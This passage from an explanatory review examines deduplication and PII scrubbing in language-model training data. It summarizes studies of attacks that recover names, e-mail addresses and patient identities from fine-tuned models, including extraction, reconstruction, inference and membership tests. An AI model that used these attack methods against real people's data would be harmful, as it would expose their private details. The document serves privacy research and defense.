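Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They took 1,000 web documents and altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German, and computed each text's *gradient*, the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of several altered versions were no closer to the original's than those of unrelated English documents. In more capable models, these gradients were consistently closer. Kazdan and colleagues infer that texts with the same meaning act increasingly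 like exact duplicates as models improve.

The two findings can both be true because the studies measured different things. The Imperial team measured how much a similar text helps a model retain one particular wording. Kazdan's team, concerned about wasted training data and poorer performance, measured whether two texts change a model in similar ways. An English sentence about a patient's diagnosis and its French translation could both teach a model the diagnosis without making the exact English sentence much more probable. The diagnosis is sensitive in any wording, but neither study tested whether translations or paraphrases make a secret easier to extract.

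Model size could also explain some of the difference. The Imperial team continued training existing models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and it says that meaning may play a larger role in bigger models trained from scratch. Its smallest model, with 125 million parameters, gave near-duplicates slightly more weight than the larger models did, which would be consistent with small models relying more on wording. Kazdan's team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize texts with the same meaning. To estimate the harm to performance, it instead trained models of up to 344 million parameters on exact repeats, which it describes as a worst case.

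### Stricter filters and their cost

Current practice can still leave near-duplicates in the data. The suffix-array step used for Olmo 3, whose training data dates from 2025, catches only repeated passages of at least 500 bytes. In ordinary English, that is more than 100 tokens, so the step is less strict than the 50-token filter on C4. If two otherwise different web pages contained the same 100-token letter, this step and the document-level steps before it would usually leave both copies.

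Some developers keep certain repeats on purpose. According to ZeroEntropy, a company that makes search models, the 2024 dataset FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each web snapshot but not between snapshots, because they thought a page that keeps reappearing may be more important. DCLM's and RedPajama-V2's developers, who also made open datasets, removed duplicates across all snapshots, and the difference in model performance was small.

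The simplest way to make deduplication stricter is to match shorter sequences. Shilov and colleagues estimate that a 20-token filter might remove the near-duplicates that contribute most to memorization. But they estimate it would still leave thousands of near-duplicates per passage at distances of 20 to 50 edits, each contributing at least 0.2 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. It would also leave gaps in many documents and discard useful text. In the articles on French communes, for example, the repeated sentences give the facts their context, and deleting them could leave a list of names and numbers.

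A filter could instead count edits, which would catch the form letters, but this takes far more computation. The search of SlimPajama took 96 hours on 80 processors, though it covered only a few hundred passages and a twentieth of the dataset. Filtering by meaning also takes a lot of computation, because a program must first convert every document into a numerical representation. ZeroEntropy reports that developers mostly do not yet do this at pretraining scale. Similarity in meaning may also be the wrong thing to filter for when protecting privacy, if memorization depends mainly on wording.

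Chudnovsky and colleagues found that leaving repeats in can also waste computing power. A somewhat stricter filter could therefore improve both privacy and performance, up to the point where the loss of useful text outweighs the gain. Shilov and colleagues did not train a model on data filtered by edit distance, so their results do not show where that point lies.

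## Masking personal details: the fine-tuning experiments

Even a perfect deduplication filter would leave one copy of every name, address and diagnosis in the data. Scrubbing is meant to remove that last copy, and researchers have tested it mainly in fine-tuning.

### Tag, replace, train

A scrubber processes the dataset sentence by sentence. Its tagger marks text it identifies as personal, the scrubber replaces that text, and the developer trains the model on the result. The model cannot memorize a detail that the scrubber removed everywhere, but any detail the tagger missed goes into training unchanged.

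Developers can choose among several kinds of replacement. Take the sentence "Maria Keller saw Jonas Frei in Bern":

| Replacement | Result |
|---|---|
| Blank mask | ____ saw ____ in ____ |
| Type label | NAME saw NAME in PLACE |
| Consistent pseudonym | Person 71 saw Person 12 in Place 8 |

Replacing a name with a type label preserves more of the sentence's meaning than leaving a blank. A consistent pseudonym preserves still more. If Maria Keller is Person 71 throughout the dataset, the model can learn from her whole history, but an attacker can also link her records. If one record describes Person 71 as a judge and another says she has a rare disease, the two together may identify her. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses blank masks, which give the most privacy but reduce usefulness somewhat.

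The protection depends on the tagger's recall. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on clinical records in which a modern tagger found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers. Even 97% leaves many people exposed if their names recur. If the tagger finds each mention with probability r, and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n mentions is

1 − rⁿ.

For a person named 20 times, that is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. At 80% recall it would be about 99%.

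Real errors may not be independent. A tagger that doesn't recognize an unusual surname may miss it every time and catch all 20 mentions of a common one. Fewer than 46% of people would then have an unmasked mention, but those who did would have more of them.

### Three attacks on fine-tuned GPT-2

Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes on three datasets: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the Enron e-mails, and online reviews of health-care providers. They tested three attacks, each assuming that the attacker knows more than in the previous one. All three require only the model's next-token probabilities.

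In *extraction*, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and tries to recover any PII in it. The team generated about 4 million tokens from each model without a prompt and ran a tagger over the output to find names.

In *reconstruction*, the attacker has a training sentence with its PII masked and tries to restore one missing name. A public model first fills in any other masks. The attacker then samples 64 continuations from the fine-tuned model, tries each name they contain in the gap, and guesses the one that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity. Using the text after the gap makes a large difference. On the court cases, this method restored 18% of names from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), compared with 6% for an older method that used only the text before the gap.

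In *inference*, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right answer. The attack on the same model picked the right one from 100 candidates 70% of the time and from 500 candidates 51% of the time.

An attacker could get masked sentences if a court ordered a company to release its training data with the PII redacted. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested this case on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills gaps using the text on both sides. After the model was fine-tuned on unredacted Enron e-mails, the attack exactly restored 40.5% of e-mail addresses, up from 1.4%, and 28.9% of phone numbers, up from 0.3%. Redacting the released copy therefore gives little protection if the developer trained on the original.

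Lukas and colleagues compared scrubbing with differential privacy (DP), which limits how much any one record can affect the model. They excluded PII that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning, such as the names of famous people. These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases:

| Measure | No defense | Scrubbing | DP (ε = 8) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of PII recovered | 23% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
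| Extraction: share of guesses that were real | 30% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Reconstruction accuracy | 18% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Inference accuracy, 100 candidates | 70% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| Membership inference AUC | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity | 9 | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Both defenses made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Much of the decline from scrubbing may come from withholding names, because the undefended model's perplexity also rose to 14 when the team masked the PII in its output.

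DP also left some leakage on the other datasets, where extraction recovered 2.3% of the names in the e-mails and 6.5% of those in the health reviews, compared with 7.2% and 13.6% without a defense. Names probably still leaked because the same name can occur in many records, which weakens DP's protection. Names that occurred only once sometimes leaked from the undefended models but never from the DP models.

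The number of times a model generated a piece of PII rose roughly in proportion to how often that PII occurred in the training data. Earlier work by Kandpal and colleagues had found a steeper, superlinear increase. Lukas and colleagues point out that they fine-tuned existing models and counted PII, whereas Kandpal and colleagues trained models from scratch and counted arbitrary text. If the linear pattern also holds for mentions that a scrubber misses, halving the misses would roughly halve the leakage.

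### Why the scrubbed model scored zero

The best-known figure from this paper, a leak of about 3% of PII, is the result for DP. The scrubbed model scored 0%, but Lukas and colleagues used the same tagger to scrub the data and to measure the leaks, so we can learn little from that score about what scrubbing misses.

Suppose the tagger does not recognize the surname "Nkemdirim". The name stays in the training data, and the model may memorize and generate it. The tagger also misses it in the output, so it is never counted. The team's list of names to look for also came from the tagger, and scrubbing had removed every name on that list, so a score near zero was almost certain. The 1% accuracy in the inference test is what random guessing among 100 candidates would achieve.

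Lukas and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue indirectly that scrubbed models still leak. They cite results from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, the court cases that human annotators labeled. Taggers trained on those labels found 84% to 93% of the PII, and taggers without that training found 77%, so 7% to 23% would remain in the training text. Since undefended models leak PII they were trained on, a scrubbed model should leak some of what remains. The argument is sound, but it gives no estimate of how much PII leaks.

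The membership result is more direct evidence, though of a different kind of leak. An AUC of 0.82 means that the scrubbed model still retained a good deal about its training sentences, even without the names. Someone who holds a distinctive account of a case could use this to find out whether the case was in the training data. Adding DP reduced the AUC to chance.

### Attacks that do not rely on the tagger

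Measuring what a tagger missed requires a list of PII from another source. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) used known pairs of names and e-mail addresses from the Enron archive. They attacked two versions of LLaMA-7B, an older open model from Meta. One was fine-tuned on the original e-mails and the other on a copy scrubbed with Flair, a widely used tagger. The attacker prompted the models with either the real text that preceded an address or only the person's name, in phrases such as "The email address of Maria Keller is". The table gives the share of 308 addresses that the attacks recovered.

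| Prompt | Queries per person | Not scrubbed | Scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real preceding text | 1 | 37.7% | 15.2% |
| Real preceding text | 256 | 60.4% | 34.4% |
| Name only | 1 | 10.7% | 3.5% |
| Name only | 256 | 30.2% | 17.2% |

With 256 queries, scrubbing cut the leakage by a little under half. Single-query tests overstate the benefit of scrubbing, because the name-only attack on the scrubbed model recovered five times as many addresses with repeated queries.

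Some of these addresses probably did not come from mentions that Flair missed. An attacker's model can predict an address from a person's name and employer, and the Enron archive has been public for so long that parts of it may have been in LLaMA's pretraining data. GPT-J, which was pretrained on the archive, produced 33.6% of the addresses when prompted with the real preceding text and 14.0% when prompted with the name alone, before any fine-tuning. Those rates are close to the scrubbed LLaMA's. Because they come from a different model, they don't measure how much of the scrubbed model's leakage was due to scrubbing errors, but they are a reason not to attribute all of it to those errors.

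A better tagger would not stop every leak. Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025), in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, fine-tuned RoBERTa Large, a model that predicts missing words, on hospital discharge summaries in which an "X" replaced each direct identifier. They then tried to identify the patients in the training data by counting how many words unique to each patient the model predicted. In a small collection, even "vertebra" may occur in only one person's file, and an ordinary tagger has no reason to mask it. When the test wrongly flagged 1% of patients outside the training data, it correctly identified 27% of those in it, compared with 31% when the records were not scrubbed. The figure fell to 2% when the team left the records unscrubbed but used identifiers and words unique to one patient only as context, never training the model to predict them.

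The effect of masking direct identifiers varied by model. For BERT, a smaller model, the test identified 15% of patients with scrubbing and 11% without. The test is demanding for any defense because it assumes the attacker already has the training records. Boutet and colleagues designed it for a hospital that wants to check its own model before sharing it.

### Misses, false alarms and unusable answers

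Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, used invented PII so that the model would not already have seen it. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and used a language model to add turns in which the user asks for help that requires personal details, such as writing an e-mail to a doctor. Because the details were invented, they also knew what a scrubber should find.

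The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the unscrubbed conversations. Given only a person's name, their attack placed the right e-mail address among its top 50 guesses for 15.9% of people in the medical data. The figure was 7.9% before fine-tuning, so about half of the successes could have come from guessing. The attack almost never found a date of birth from the name alone. In a related test where the attacker knew the person's symptoms, the number of times a detail appeared in the data had no consistent effect on the attack's success, but no detail appeared more than nine times.

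They then scrubbed both datasets with Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, and the results were nearly identical. In this table, recall is the share of real details that got a mask of any type, and precision is the share of masks that covered a real detail.

| Type of detail | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Name | 100% | 69% |
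| Date or time | 100% | 13% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |

Presidio was excellent at masking details with a regular form but poor at masking locations, which can be anything from a city to a full street address. It left 38% of location mentions with no mask at all. Furukawa and Oprea write that nearly half remained unmasked, but their figure includes mentions that Presidio masked under the wrong label. Presidio caught every date, but 87% of its date masks covered something else, often a ZIP code or a quantity of medication.

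These errors affected the models trained on the scrubbed data, although perplexity rose only slightly, from 2.37 to 2.47 on the medical data and from 2.25 to 2.37 on the legal data. The models learned to write the masks themselves. When a user asked for nearby hospitals and supplied a list, the answer might contain the mask for a person where a hospital's name belonged. On tasks that required personal details, the share of answers without masks fell from 100% to 64.3% for medical questions and 84.8% for legal ones. This measure doesn't cover whether the rest of the answer is right, so the share of useful answers may be lower.

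Furukawa and Oprea showed that more than a third of location mentions went into training, but they did not attack the scrubbed models, so they did not measure how many of those mentions an attacker could recover.

Replacing personal details with realistic substitutes is one way to avoid teaching a model to write masks. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, kept the first occurrence of each e-mail address in 10,000 Enron messages and replaced every later one with a random look-alike. For example, "jane.doe@example.com" might become "jane.marsh@example.org". The most common address had originally appeared 879 times. Extraction from GPT-2 XL fell by about 81% on average, while perplexity rose by 5.7%. Removing the e-mail headers that contained repeated addresses reduced extraction by only 69% and raised perplexity by 24%. The method works more like deduplication than scrubbing,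 since one real copy of every address remains. Joshi and Smith tested it only on e-mail addresses and only with general web text as prompts, so an attacker who knows a person's name might extract more addresses.

### When removing one address exposes another

Scrubbing and deletion requests remove some people's details and leave other people's in place. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that this can put the people whose details remain at greater risk. They inserted e-mail addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, recorded which addresses it produced, deleted those from the data, and fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again on what remained.

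The retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but the same prompts now extracted others that they had not extracted before. The team repeated the deletion and retraining until no new addresses appeared, which took four rounds. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs, the team trained five more models on the full data. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion.

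The newly exposed addresses already had low perplexity in the first model, so they were probably close to extractable from the start. The effect was also small in absolute terms, since each round extracted fewer than one address in a thousand. Different prompts might have extracted more.

Large-scale PII removal still appears to help overall. When Borkar and colleagues sampled the models' output more randomly, they extracted 283 addresses from a model trained on the full set and 57 from one trained on half of it. The remaining addresses are also harder to extract when the training data contains fewer others. Of the addresses in one fixed tenth of the set, they extracted 5 from a model trained on that tenth alone and 39 from one trained on the full set. A person whose address a scrubber misses may therefore be safer if the scrubber has caught most of the others.

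Borkar and colleagues found 177 e-mail addresses that became extractable only later in training, after the model had seen other text with similar names. When they removed the text with overlapping names and repeated that part of the training, only 10 of the addresses became extractable. Partial scrubbing that masks someone's e-mail address but leaves the same name elsewhere in the data may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

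### Filtering in current practice

Google filters personal information out of the training data for its Gemma models. Borkar and colleagues describe this practice as common and cite Google's 2024 Gemma report as an example. Google later audited Gemma 3 and found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorized. This result is consistent with the filter working, but the audit did not compare the model with one trained on unfiltered data, so it cannot show how much the filter contributed.

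Newer taggers rely more on context. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds and masks PII in large volumes of text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*, it covers eight categories, including passwords, and developers can adjust how aggressively it masks. It performs worse on non-English text, and OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses.

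Even a very accurate tagger covers only the categories its developers chose. In Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organization, warns that AI models can violate privacy in ways that PII filtering cannot detect. For example, Boutet and colleagues identified patients from ordinary medical words.
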